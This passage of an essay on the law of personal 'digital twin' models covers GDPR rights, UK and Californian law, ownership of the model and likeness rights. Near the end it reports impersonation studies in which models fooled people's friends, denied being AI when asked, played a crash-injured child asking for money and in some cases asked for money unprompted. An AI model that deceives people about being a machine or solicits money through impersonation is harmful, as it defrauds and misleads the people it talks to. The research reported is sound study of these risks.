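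Even if her definition is safe, her data could become easier to use for training. The Council also wants to allow sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards, and to clarify the legal ground for training on personal data generally. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German site Netzpolitik, Rudl (2026) argues that this would free up personal data for AI and weaken privacy. The effect on a model fine-tuned on a thousand life stories would depend on the safeguards in the final text.

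The "AI Omnibus", a separate law with a similar name, is already in force. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) distinguishes it from the "Data Omnibus", which contains the GDPR proposals. The AI Omnibus amends the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on it on 7 May, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It did not change the GDPR's definition of personal data.

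### Are sensitive inferences special category data?

*OT* (case C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held in 2022 that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

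In the later *Meta Platforms* case, the Court added that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. So if a model wrongly labels Nuala a practising Catholic, or an insurer's test wrongly flags her as a drinker, the law should protect her as it would if the label were true.

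If text counted as special category data whenever a sensitive trait could be inferred from it, almost any long text would qualify, because language models can infer so much from ordinary conversation. The rule would then not help identify which texts need most care. The UK regulator's guidance is narrower. It generally doesn't count an educated guess as special category data unless the organisation is fairly certain of it or means to treat someone differently because of it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a model that could infer a trait but has not been asked to.

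For most personal value models, it should be possible to determine whether special category data is involved when someone queries the model. A supermarket's loyalty-card records may or may not be special category data when stored in a database. But once the supermarket puts them into a model and asks for the shopper's religion, it is deliberately producing special category data and in most cases would need explicit consent. The supermarket can comply by blocking such questions.

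### When is a trained model anonymous?

If Nuala's record is in a prompt, the GDPR clearly applies to the record and to the answers. Whether it applies to a model fine-tuned on her record is a harder question, because the model consists of numbers and contains no readable sentence about her. The European Data Protection Board addressed this question at the request of Ireland's regulator in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024.

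The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data from the model about the people whose data it was trained on, and that users could obtain such data through their questions, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and developers should be able to show documents and test results as evidence.

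The Board considers that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. An adapter trained to answer as Nuala is very similar, so the adapter itself is personal data. She can demand its deletion, and anyone who buys it takes on data protection duties.

In the European Data Protection Board's view, a model fine-tuned on a thousand people to predict the answers of others could qualify as anonymous if tests show that nobody can recover any participant's story from it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had gone further in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply only to the models' inputs and outputs. The Board's view carries more weight with regulators across the EU, but the Court of Justice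 has not ruled on the question and could disagree with both.

Whether a model is anonymous matters most when the developer trained it unlawfully. The Board says regulators may fine the developer, or order it to delete part of the dataset or even the whole model. A company that takes over someone else's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation unless someone feeds it new personal data. A company could therefore break the law to gather a thousand interviews, pay the fine, and possibly keep a useful model. The GDPR would apply again as soon as the company put Nuala's record in the prompt.

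### What Nuala can demand

The GDPR gives her a set of rights against any controller, which normally has a month to respond.

| Right | What it gives Nuala | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of her transcript, the interviewer's notes and stored predictions about her | National law may restrict it for research |
| Portability | The data she provided, in a file that another system can read | Applies only if the ground is consent or a contract, and leaves out predictions |
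| Erasure | Deletion of her data, and notice to the recipients where feasible | Doesn't apply if deletion would seriously impair research |
| Objection | An end to the use she objects to | Public-interest research may continue, but direct marketing must stop |

The right of access covers data that already exist, so Nuala can see the simulated answers that the university has stored under her name, but she probably can't insist on questioning the model herself to get new ones. If a model has helped to make an automated decision about her, she can also ask how. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

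The right to data portability could give Nuala a good part of the independence that Jurcys and colleagues want from ownership. When a model works by reading the record in a prompt, she can move the model by moving the transcript. But she loses the right if the university chose public task as its legal basis. The right is also less useful if years of private training have gone into an adapter, because it covers only data the person provided, and European regulators don't count a company's inferences as such data.

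A university would struggle to use the research exception to refuse a single erasure request, since losing one participant hardly impairs a large study. It would have a better argument if hundreds of participants asked at once.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A firm that sells predictions from Nuala's model to landlords could fall under this rule, even if a person at each letting agency gives the final approval.

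### Correcting a model that misstates someone's views

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate personal data and fill in incomplete data. If the speech software transcribed Nuala's "I never voted for them" as "I voted for them", the university must fix the transcript. If she has changed her mind since the interview, the transcript is still an accurate record of what she said that day. She can still add a statement of what she thinks now, which is needed if the model is meant to predict her current views.

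A wrong guess from a correct transcript is a harder case. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. A candidate can't use data protection law to correct his wrong exam answers, because the script exists to show what he knew on the day and it does so accurately. Similarly, a university measuring how often its model misjudges people has to keep the wrong predictions, because the model would seem perfect if every participant replaced them with right ones. An insurer that files "opposes assisted dying" under Nuala's name can't make this argument, because it treats the guess as a fact about her.

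The insurer might relabel the entry as an estimate with a 70% chance of being right. An estimate can be accurate even if the prediction turns out false, and readers would at least know the entry is uncertain. But relabeling makes no difference to Nuala if the insurer still acts as though she holds the view.

How to make the correction depends on how the model works. If the model stores answers, the university can overwrite the old one. If it relies on a record in the prompt, the university can add "I support assisted dying" to that record. If it uses an adapter, the university has to retrain it or add a separate list of corrected answers that the system checks first. None of these methods guarantees that related answers will change. Nuala could correct the model on assisted dying and find that it still gives her old view when someone asks about patients with dementia. A sensible university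 would rerun a set of related questions after each correction.

People also can't correct every error in a model of them. With the full interview, Park and colleagues' model got about 46 of 150 survey questions wrong for a typical participant, and participants changed about 31 of their own answers within two weeks. If Nuala spent an evening correcting all 46, some of her corrections would be out of date within a month.

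Correcting a sensitive guess also means revealing the truth. To stop a model from describing her as a practising Catholic, Nuala would have to tell its owner what she believes now. She may prefer that the owner delete the guess and block the model from answering questions about her religion, and she can try to get this by using her rights to erasure and objection. This should probably be the normal remedy for guesses about religion, health and sexuality, because it removes the false statement without collecting another sensitive fact.

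### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts into binding law what the EU leaves to the GDPR's non-binding recitals. People may consent to an area of scientific research before its purposes can be fully identified, if the request meets recognised ethical standards and, where possible, lets them agree to only part of the research. The Act covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial research. A British polling company would therefore have a clearer argument than an Irish one that building digital twins is scientific research, though it would still be hard to argue that selling advertising advice from them is.

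*Data (Use and Access) Act* (Rijo, 2026) reports that almost all of the Act's data protection provisions were in force by November 2026. They include a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interests against the individual's. Market research isn't among the purposes Rijo names, and direct marketing still needs the balancing test. The Act also lifted what was in effect a ban on serious decisions made only by machine. Since 5 February 2026 these decisions have generally been lawful with safeguards, although tighter rules remain for special category data. This makes it easier to act on a model's predictions in Britain than in Ireland.

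The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the California Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to describing a personal value model. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile "reflecting the consumer's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes", among other things. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it drew them from public information, but need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. A 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The statute therefore covers explicitly what Europeans have to piece together from *Nowak* and the Board's opinion.

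The Californian law is weaker in other respects. It applies only to for-profit businesses that are fairly large or trade heavily in data, so Stanford's study falls outside it. A business generally has to give notice before it collects personal information, but it doesn't need consent. The law's list of sensitive information includes religion, health and union membership, but not political opinions. The right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the consumer, which seems to exclude the inferences. A consumer can ask for corrections, but the regulations let the business delete a disputed item instead if that doesn't harm the consumer.

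### The British proposal to ban unauthorised twins

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wants to require consent for building any digital twin. She introduced the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill on 9 September 2026. In the press release *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (2026), she objected to "stealth-twinning", in which platforms model people from their friends, purchases and viewing habits to predict what they will do. Her committee had asked for a right to reset such algorithms in 2025, without success.

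Her outline of the bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, provisionally defines a digital twin as "a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual", made with any technology to simulate human appearance or cognitive performance, with characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. Nobody could create one without explicit consent, in the sense that UK law already uses for special category data. Children under 13 could not consent. Exemptions would include "educational research purposes" and people who have died.

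A personal value model fits the definition well, but it's unclear how much else does. According to the press release, the bill would cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The bill's long title, as UK Parliament records it, refers to software that uses personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". A film service's recommendations would fall under either description, though few people would call them a replica of the viewer. If every such system needed explicit consent, people would face many more consent boxes and would probably click through them. A ban limited to systems that answer or act as a particular person would be easier to take seriously.

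The research exemption has the opposite problem. If "educational research" means work done at universities, a university could model Nuala without asking her, and the bill wouldn't protect her where builders collect the richest records. If it means research about education, her study isn't exempt. Either way, existing law would usually require consent or a research safeguard for data about her religion and health. The bill would make the most difference to commercial models built from data that isn't sensitive, for which a company can now rely on its legitimate interests.

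The bill has not become law. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, judged it unlikely to pass without government support. The Commons listed its second reading for 13 November, after which it would still need to go through a committee stage and then the Lords. Bills introduced this way seldom get that far, and MPs often use them to bring an issue to ministers' attention.

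### Where the law is silent

People who want firm duties on whoever holds the data already have most of them, at least on paper. The gap that should worry them most concerns shared models that pass the Board's test of anonymity. A company could use such a model to infer private facts about someone who never took part, and that person would have rights only once the company applied the model to their data. Enforcement is another weakness. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the British rules on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators.

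The GDPR also supports the research view, since it gives researchers more freedom than it gives advertisers. But the holder continues to have duties after an ethics board approves a study. Nuala can still ask for her file, and no board can waive her brother's rights.

The GDPR gives people some of the control that defenders of ownership want, but it doesn't give them property rights. Nuala can move her transcript elsewhere, and if the university relies on her consent to process her data, she can make it stop by withdrawing that consent. The GDPR doesn't entitle her to a share of what a company earns from her model or settle who owns the adapter.

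Data protection law mostly doesn't cover Danaher and Nyholm's further conditions. It requires openness towards Nuala, but gives little protection to the neighbour who chats with her model and mistakes it for her. It also doesn't require the university to let Nuala try the model before other people do, or to show that the model benefits anyone.

Data protection law may not cover the kind of simulation people would mind most. Suppose Nuala's former husband builds a model of her from old messages and talks to it at home. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so she probably has no claim against him under it as long as he keeps the model to himself, even if Young would say he has wronged her. The exemption doesn't cover the company that hosts his chatbot, so she could at least demand that the company account for the messages it holds.

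## Can a person own the model built from them?

Today, different people own different parts of a personal value model, and no one owns all of it. The person it describes often holds only the copyright in her own wording, which is one of the least useful parts. The most developed proposal for giving her more covers only data she already controls. Laws that protect a person's likeness cover things like her name, face and voice, but not what she values or how she reasons.

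### Who holds each part

Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026), in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, describe the existing law on AI copies of people as fragmented. Nuala's model illustrates how the law is fragmented.

| Part | Who controls it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about Nuala | Nobody owns them | Copyright doesn't cover facts |
| Her transcript | Nuala probably owns the wording; the university holds the file | Copyright and the consent form |
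| An adapter trained on her | Whoever has the file | Secrecy and contract |
| The language model and other software | The companies that made them | Copyright, trade secrets and licences |
| The model's answers | Mostly the university | Its contract with the AI company |

Copyright protects how someone expresses a fact, but anyone can use the fact itself. A company can still treat a collection of facts as a trade secret if the facts are secret, they are worth money because they are secret, and the company takes reasonable steps to guard them. A survey firm's panel files could easily qualify, but what Nuala knows about herself probably doesn't, because she tells it to her friends.

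Irish law treats spoken words as a literary work once someone records them with the speaker's consent, so Nuala probably owns the copyright in her longer answers unless the consent form transfers it. This gives her very little control over the model, because the university could replace every sentence she owns with a bullet-point summary and, judging by Park and colleagues' results, lose almost no accuracy.

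It's unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. In practice, whoever has the adapter controls it. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. If the university used an open-weight model, Nuala could run a copy anywhere. If a company hosts the base model and later retires it, the adapter becomes useless.

Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* considers who should own an article written with someone's AI twin. One candidate is the twin's owner, who supplied the years of knowledge behind the article. Another is the user, who chose and framed the question and might produce more if the law rewarded that effort. A third possibility is that nobody owns the article, which is the US Copyright Office's position on works that no human created. The post suggests splitting authorship into separate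 questions, such as who supplied the knowledge, who controlled the writing and who takes responsibility for the final text.

That seems sensible for articles but matters little for surveys, since copyright wouldn't cover an answer like "strongly agree" whoever produced it. AI companies' terms commonly give the customer any rights in the output. Here the customer is the university, and Nuala isn't a party to the contract.

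### The ghost and the shell

Jurcys and colleagues think the law should protect Nuala's data better. It has elaborate rules for the software and servers but few for the data. They argue that property law could correct this without a new test, because Western legal systems, following Roman law, already recognise ownership of an asset when it has clear boundaries, one person controls it exclusively, and it has value to that person.

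They apply this test to what they call a personal data enclave, a private store online or on the person's own device. The limits of the store define the asset's boundaries. Nuala's password gives her exclusive control, and people's fear of leaks is evidence that they value their data. They argue that a person who owns the data also owns the twin, since "the data vault is worth nothing if it is empty".

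Park and colleagues' results partly support the view that the data matter most. Their fine-tuned Qwen model was far more accurate with a person's interview and survey answers than with a demographic profile. But about six percentage points of that accuracy came from training on other participants' records. If supplying data gives someone a claim to the model, the other participants also have a claim.

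Fine-tuning also makes the ghost hard to separate from the shell. Roman lawyers had a similar problem with wine made from another person's grapes, and disagreed about who owned it. Under the emperor Justinian's compromise, the owner of the materials owned the new thing if it could be turned back into them, and otherwise the maker did. By analogy, Nuala would own a model given her transcript in a prompt, because anyone can take the transcript out again. The university would own the adapter, because nobody can reliably turn weights back into an interview. Jurcys and colleagues call the ghost and the shell "inseparable" once they form a twin, which makes it harder to argue that ownership of the twin depends on the ghost alone.

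A more serious difficulty is that this kind of ownership, as Jurcys and colleagues state, covers only the data inside the enclave. Nuala could use her legal right of access to collect copies of her data from Google, her doctor and her supermarket, and the combined collection would be unique to her. But the supermarket would keep its original receipts, which are all it needs to predict what she will buy. Her ownership would cover only the copies she already controls and give her no new control over those receipts.

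Fenwick and Jurcys would also give people ownership of any replica a company makes of them, including the right to transfer or delete it. That would help Nuala against the supermarket, but the argument from the enclave can't support it, because the supermarket's data were never in her data store. Fenwick and Jurcys rely instead on the idea that the twin is an extension of the person, the part of the theory that Annoni and colleagues reject.

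### What individual control would change

Suppose Nuala's study began again with privacy as the default. Her transcript would go into her own store, where a program would clean it and combine it with any other data she had added. Nobody else could see it until she agreed, and she would set the conditions. The university would send its 150 questions to the store and get the answers back.

Withdrawal would be much simpler, because no researcher would have a copy of the transcript. Nuala would close the connection, though the university would keep the answers it had already received.

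Research would become harder. Nobody at the university could read the transcript to find out why a prediction was wrong, and other scientists couldn't rerun the study if some participants had closed their stores. The design keeps Nuala's life story from outside companies only if the language model runs on her own device, and a model small enough for that might predict her answers less accurately.

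Nuala would also depend on whoever supplied the store. Jurcys and colleagues compare three products. Someone who buys a mechanical watch never has to deal with its maker again, while a fitness tracker's owner needs the maker's app to read the results. An AI twin needs its host every time it answers, so the host must not be able to cut the owner off. No company can reasonably promise to run an obsolete model forever, but it could more realistically be required to give Nuala a year's notice and everything she needs to move the twin, including any adapter, which her right to portability doesn't cover.

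Most of these benefits come from where the data are stored, and a university could provide them by contract without changing property law. Ownership would also give Nuala a claim against people who had signed no contract, such as a thief who copied the store or a broker who bought the copy. In Europe, data protection law already gives her rights against the broker, so the practical gain might be modest. It would be larger in places without such a law.

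### Objections to owning data

Lothar Determann, an American lawyer, argued in *No One Owns Data* (2019) that the law should not create property rights in data. One reason to agree is that facts aren't scarce. If ten researchers learn that Nuala supports a strike, she still knows it as well as before, whereas a neighbour who grazes his sheep on her field leaves her with less grass. Because facts can't be used up, they avoid the tragedy of the commons that Jurcys and colleagues mention, in which people overuse a resource that nobody owns until it runs out.

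Jurcys and colleagues reply that scholars rejected ownership because they discussed "data" in the abstract, as if it meant all information, at a time when platforms held nearly all of it. A locked store, by contrast, is a definite thing. This reply partly works, since a neighbour who knows Nuala's views from conversation would infringe nothing. But owning the store would give her no property right in the facts themselves, even against someone who learned them in another way. Jurcys and colleagues also blame lobbying by large technology companies for the turn away from ownership, which may be true but doesn't address the argument about scarcity.

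A person's skill, unlike a fact, can be scarce. Fenwick and Jurcys cite work by Miyahara and Shimizu (2025) on how a rare talent loses value when someone clones it. A hundred copies of an admired editor could leave the editor with less work. This is a reason to give skilled people some control over copying, much as copyright does for writers. The reason is weaker in Nuala's case, because one person's opinions on zoning sell for almost nothing.

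Data also often concern several people. Determann gives the example of a connected car, which records its driver, its passengers and other people on the road. Jurcys and colleagues start from the principle that data belong to the person they come from "or to whom it pertains". The story of the arrest comes from Nuala and pertains to her brother, so under this principle both own it, with no way to choose between them.

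The argument that a sole owner looks after what she owns doesn't help here, because if Nuala licensed her transcript, she would receive the fee and her brother would bear much of the privacy risk. Joint ownership might let either of them block the other. It would be better for Nuala to own the record subject to her brother's data protection rights, just as someone can own a field that others have a right to cross.

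Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, argued in *Beyond Data Ownership* (2022) that treating personal data as property would magnify the existing weaknesses of consent. Sellers know less than buyers about what will happen to the data, they have little bargaining power, and their ownership wouldn't cover what a buyer infers from it. People in China can already license their faces for AI-generated short dramas, according to 6PR's *AI digital twins* (2026). Ben Farrell, an adviser interviewed by the station, warned about fine print on where and how often producers may use a face. Someone licensing a face can at least imagine it being used in a film they dislike, but Nuala couldn't list the questions that buyers might put to her model. She might still sell it if she were behind on her rent.

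Selling a model could also end control that a data right would let the person keep. Cofone calls this moral hazard, because a buyer who has already paid has little reason to prevent later harm to the seller. Jurcys and colleagues use the same term for the present system, and both can be right. Nuala never chose the careless holder her model has now. Selling it would let her choose a holder once, but that holder would be careless too.

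In a 1972 article that Jurcys and colleagues cite, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a useful distinction between three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from the holder at a price she agrees to. Under a liability rule, they can take it without her agreement but must pay damages that a court sets. If a right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it even if she wants to.

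A reasonable law for personal value models would combine these. Nuala could license her model for a stated use and period but couldn't sell it, and a company that harmed her would owe damages even if she had agreed to the use. Copyright offers a precedent, since a French novelist can sell the right to publish a book but can't give up the right to be named as its author. Fenwick and Jurcys might object that an owner should be free to transfer what she owns. But without that freedom, ownership looks much like the control data protection law already gives her, except that she could charge a fee.

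### Rights in a name, face or voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 comes closest to ordinary property. As Onwurah summarises it, everyone has a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice or likeness in any medium, and can license or transfer that right. The Act also allows claims against people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

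If a firm in Nashville sold advertisers a chatbot called "Ask Nuala Keane", Keane could probably object under the Act to the use of her name. The Act would probably no longer apply if the firm renamed the chatbot "Respondent 412", even if all its predictions stayed the same.

Denmark's proposal is not yet law, although Onwurah describes the country as having already given citizens "full ownership rights" over their likenesses. The earlier draft set a starting date of 1 July 2026, but that date passed without a law. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would allow satire and political criticism, unless the imitation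 is misinformation that seriously endangers others.

The Danish Ministry of Culture's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* shows how such a right might work, though the October bill may differ. The draft would forbid publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's "personal physical characteristics", including appearance, voice and movements, without their consent. An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with the real person, so a video that gives someone discreet fangs might still be covered, but one that gives them neon green skin and pink eyes probably wouldn't be. A clear label would usually prevent confusion too.

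The draft gives the person imitated some strong protections. The publisher has to prove that the person consented, and the person can withdraw consent at any time, although general contract law applies if the consent was part of a contract. The right covers foreigners, so Nuala could use it. The right's main purpose is to give people a clear legal basis for getting social media platforms to remove imitations. Violating it wouldn't be a crime, but the person could claim compensation.

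None of this would affect a text chatbot that answered as Nuala without her face or voice. The ministry worries about videos that make public figures appear to contradict what they stand for, which partly harms their reputation for holding certain views. But this right would not cover the same false statement if a chatbot typed it.

The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the Danish plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. The Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) took up his criticism in *Spørgsmål 26*, asking why a law meant to stop people sharing imitations belongs in copyright, which traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment. The draft partly meets this objection. It would rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act" and exclude ordinary people's likenesses from collective licensing because they are so closely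 tied to personality. But it would also let people agree to transfer the right to use an imitation, so they could still be pressured to sell it.

French law relies mainly on privacy and criminal law. Onwurah cites two articles of the criminal code, one on pictures of people and the other, Article 226-8, on deepfakes. Article 226-8 covers visual or audio content generated by an algorithm that represents someone's image or words without their consent, unless it is obviously artificial or carries a label. The article could apply if a company used a clone of Nuala's voice to read out answers her model had invented. It would be hard to apply it to a written prediction that she would vote no.

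American judges have occasionally protected more of a person's identity than face and voice. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a game board. The robot had neither her name nor her face, but viewers knew it represented her. People who know Nuala might similarly recognise her in a model with her opinions and turns of phrase. If the model had an invented name, advertisers wouldn't recognise her, and the argument would fail.

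Among these proposals, only Onwurah's British bill mentions values and preferences. It would require consent to make a digital twin but would not create a property right in the twin. That seems the better approach. Millions of people share Nuala's view of assisted dying, and none of them can sensibly own it. Letting people own a way of reasoning would be worse, since a philosopher could charge students for arguing as she does. The law can restrict using a model to predict or represent a particular person while leaving everyone free to hold the same opinions.

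### When an employee leaves

Suppose the county council builds a model from Nuala's work messages. New drivers ask it which roads flood, which villages want large-print books and whether she would waive a fine. When she retires, the council wants to keep using the model.

Copyright law mostly favours the council. In Ireland, an employer normally owns what employees write as part of their jobs, unless the two agree otherwise. Some American institutions claim more. *Once It Has Been Trained, Who Will Own My Digital Twin?* (Todd Carpenter, The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024) quotes a University of Illinois rule that gives the university all intellectual property that employees develop in their work or that anyone develops with its resources. The rule does not cover traditional academic works such as course notes and scholarly publications.

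Carpenter, who runs the American standards organisation NISO, had 67,847 sent emails and more than a million words of writing, probably enough to train a model of himself. He reads NISO's policy as allowing it to claim copyright in most of that material, object to his using it, and perhaps claim the finished model and keep running it after he retired. A court might reject a claim to the model even if it accepted one to the emails.

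Owning the copyright wouldn't free Nuala's council from its data protection duties. The council couldn't easily rely on her consent, since regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. It could probably justify keeping messages that explain past decisions, but it would find it much harder to justify simulating her judgement after she has left.

Fenwick and Jurcys would give Nuala ownership of the replica. That seems too generous if she would own everything in it, because the council paid her to learn the routes, and which roads flood isn't personal information about her. The council could put this knowledge in an ordinary handbook and delete the model. If it wants a system that decides as she would, it should negotiate that with her separately.

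Actors already have contract terms of this kind. The 2023 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood studios generally requires consent, and a reasonably specific description of the intended use, before a studio uses a digital replica of a performer. Since 2025, California has refused to enforce contract terms that let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, if the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. These protections cover voice and appearance, so they wouldn't help an office worker whose employer copied her judgement into a text chatbot, but the same terms would suit her. Nuala's contract could list the questions the model may answer, forbid the council to present the model's answers as hers, and set a fee and an end date.

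Nuala might also want a copy of the model. Carpenter suggests that someone who had worked with a personal agent for ten years might be 20% to 40% less efficient without it, and that the next employer might use an incompatible system. But the council couldn't give her the whole model, because her messages include borrowers' requests, including those of the man who wanted books on bankruptcy. She would do better to keep her own preferences and working notes in a separate file from the start, and get the council to agree in writing that the file is hers. Carpenter doubts that many people would turn down a job because of its intellectual property policy, so a union would probably have a better chance of winning that term than Nuala alone.

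## Who may speak or act through the model?

In general, nobody should speak or act as Nuala through a model of her unless she has agreed to it, and a prediction of what she would say shouldn't bind her until she approves it. That rule works while she can check what the model does, but not when she is unconscious and a doctor wants to know whether she would accept an operation. Yet an accurate model could help her most in that situation.

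Things can go wrong in three ways. An impostor may use the model without permission, to text her brother for money, for instance. Someone with permission may exceed it, as the county council would if it built a model to answer new drivers' questions and then let it approve their leave. Or everyone may keep to what she agreed to, but the model may still misstate her views while sounding just like her.

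### The Dennett experiment

Daniel Dennett agreed to one of the first serious attempts to imitate a living thinker. He cooperated with Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel on a pilot that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on his complete works. For the main experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model to each question, without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

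Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers 51% of the time, although the team had expected about 80%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. But the experiment also showed how a model can mislead people when nobody has broken a rule. Some of GPT-3's answers misstated Dennett's views, and a reader who picked one of them would have formed a false belief about what he thought.

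### Fooling friends and relatives

The experts knew Dennett's books, but a fraudster usually has to fool people who know the person being imitated. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this, using 114 participants and models of 12 people. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it was. All the models in the table could look up memories drawn from the person's messages.

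| Who was replying | Chats in which the participant thought it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with a sample chat | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a sample chat | 25% |
| A small Llama model, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| The same Llama model, fine-tuned on the full message history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Participants also mistook their real friend for a machine in 29% of chats. Fine-tuning the Llama model cost less than $5. Being close helped little, since even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted each other. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help, because the models denied it. Questions about the present worked better, such as where the other person was or what had happened in a recent halftime show. A current model could look up the show, but it would have to guess whose van was outside Nuala's house that morning.

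*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how friends and strangers ranked a volunteer's real answers against a model's imitations. The volunteer supplied ten years of private messages, and the team used several methods to make a small Qwen model answer as the volunteer would. Seven friends ranked the real answer first more often than any model's. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, preferred one model's answers to the real ones. A new bank manager would therefore be more likely than Nuala's brother to mistake a model of her for Nuala herself.

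Fine-tuning did more to reproduce the volunteer's manner, and retrieval did more to reproduce their opinions. When asked whether they were more drawn to big cities or small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning alone gave a friendly reply that both had their appeal, which wasn't the volunteer's view.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared human impostors with a model that imitated one of the paper's authors, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In ten rounds, a friend of the author chatted with the model and with another friend pretending to be him, and seven times picked the model as the real person. In 20 other rounds, friends chatted with the model and the author himself, and picked the author 13 times. If the friends had guessed at random, results at least this lopsided would have occurred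 34% of the time in the first test and 26% in the second. The study therefore doesn't establish that the model is more convincing than human impostors, or less convincing than the author himself.

Even so, 14 of the 20 friends told the researchers afterwards that they hadn't suspected any player of being an AI. These friends were also looking for an impostor, whereas someone who gets an ordinary text from Nuala usually isn't. All three studies used models that are now old or small, so a fraudster could probably do better today.

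*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that forensic tests of writing style can still tell prompted imitations from an author's own text. These tests might help investigators or a court, but Nuala's brother won't run one before he replies, and the finding may not hold for fine-tuned models.

Removing a person's style from the record may be more useful. In a small test for *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 postgraduates compared a model's reply with the one a person had sent. A third preferred the model's reply when the model had worked from the original conversation, and none did when it had worked from a paraphrase without the informal style. Writing as Nuala would be harder if her university kept only a bullet-point summary of her interview.

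### What a copied voice can't do

Criminals imitated people's writing long before language models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) discusses offenders who sent texts in their victims' style to mislead investigators. Copies of faces and voices have also caused large losses. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

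Someone who cloned Nuala's voice would still have to guess how she talks to her brother, and he might hang up if the caller asked for a loan in a way she never would. A model built from her interview could write the caller's script, including a mention of the night the guards came for him. A fraudster who wanted to deceive Nuala herself could also try out different stories on her model first.

Experiments give some support to the first of these fears. Shi and colleagues got every model they tested to take part in deceptions about money. In one example, Claude played a son or daughter who had been in a car crash, mentioned that the parents had helped buy the car, and asked for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. Many models refused a direct request to do this, but some asked for money unprompted once the researchers gave them the name of a payment account. No parent lost any money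 in this demonstration.

The fear that fraudsters will rehearse on a model of their victim is mostly conjecture. The Zurich experiment didn't settle whether inferred traits help a persuader, and Park and colleagues' interviews didn't help predict choices about money, which a fraudster would most want to predict. But victims seldom learn how a fraudster wrote a message, so a lack of documented cases would be weak evidence that nobody rehearses this way.

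Laws on likeness mostly don't reach a typed message, but fraud is a crime whatever tool the impostor uses.

### Going beyond what the person allowed

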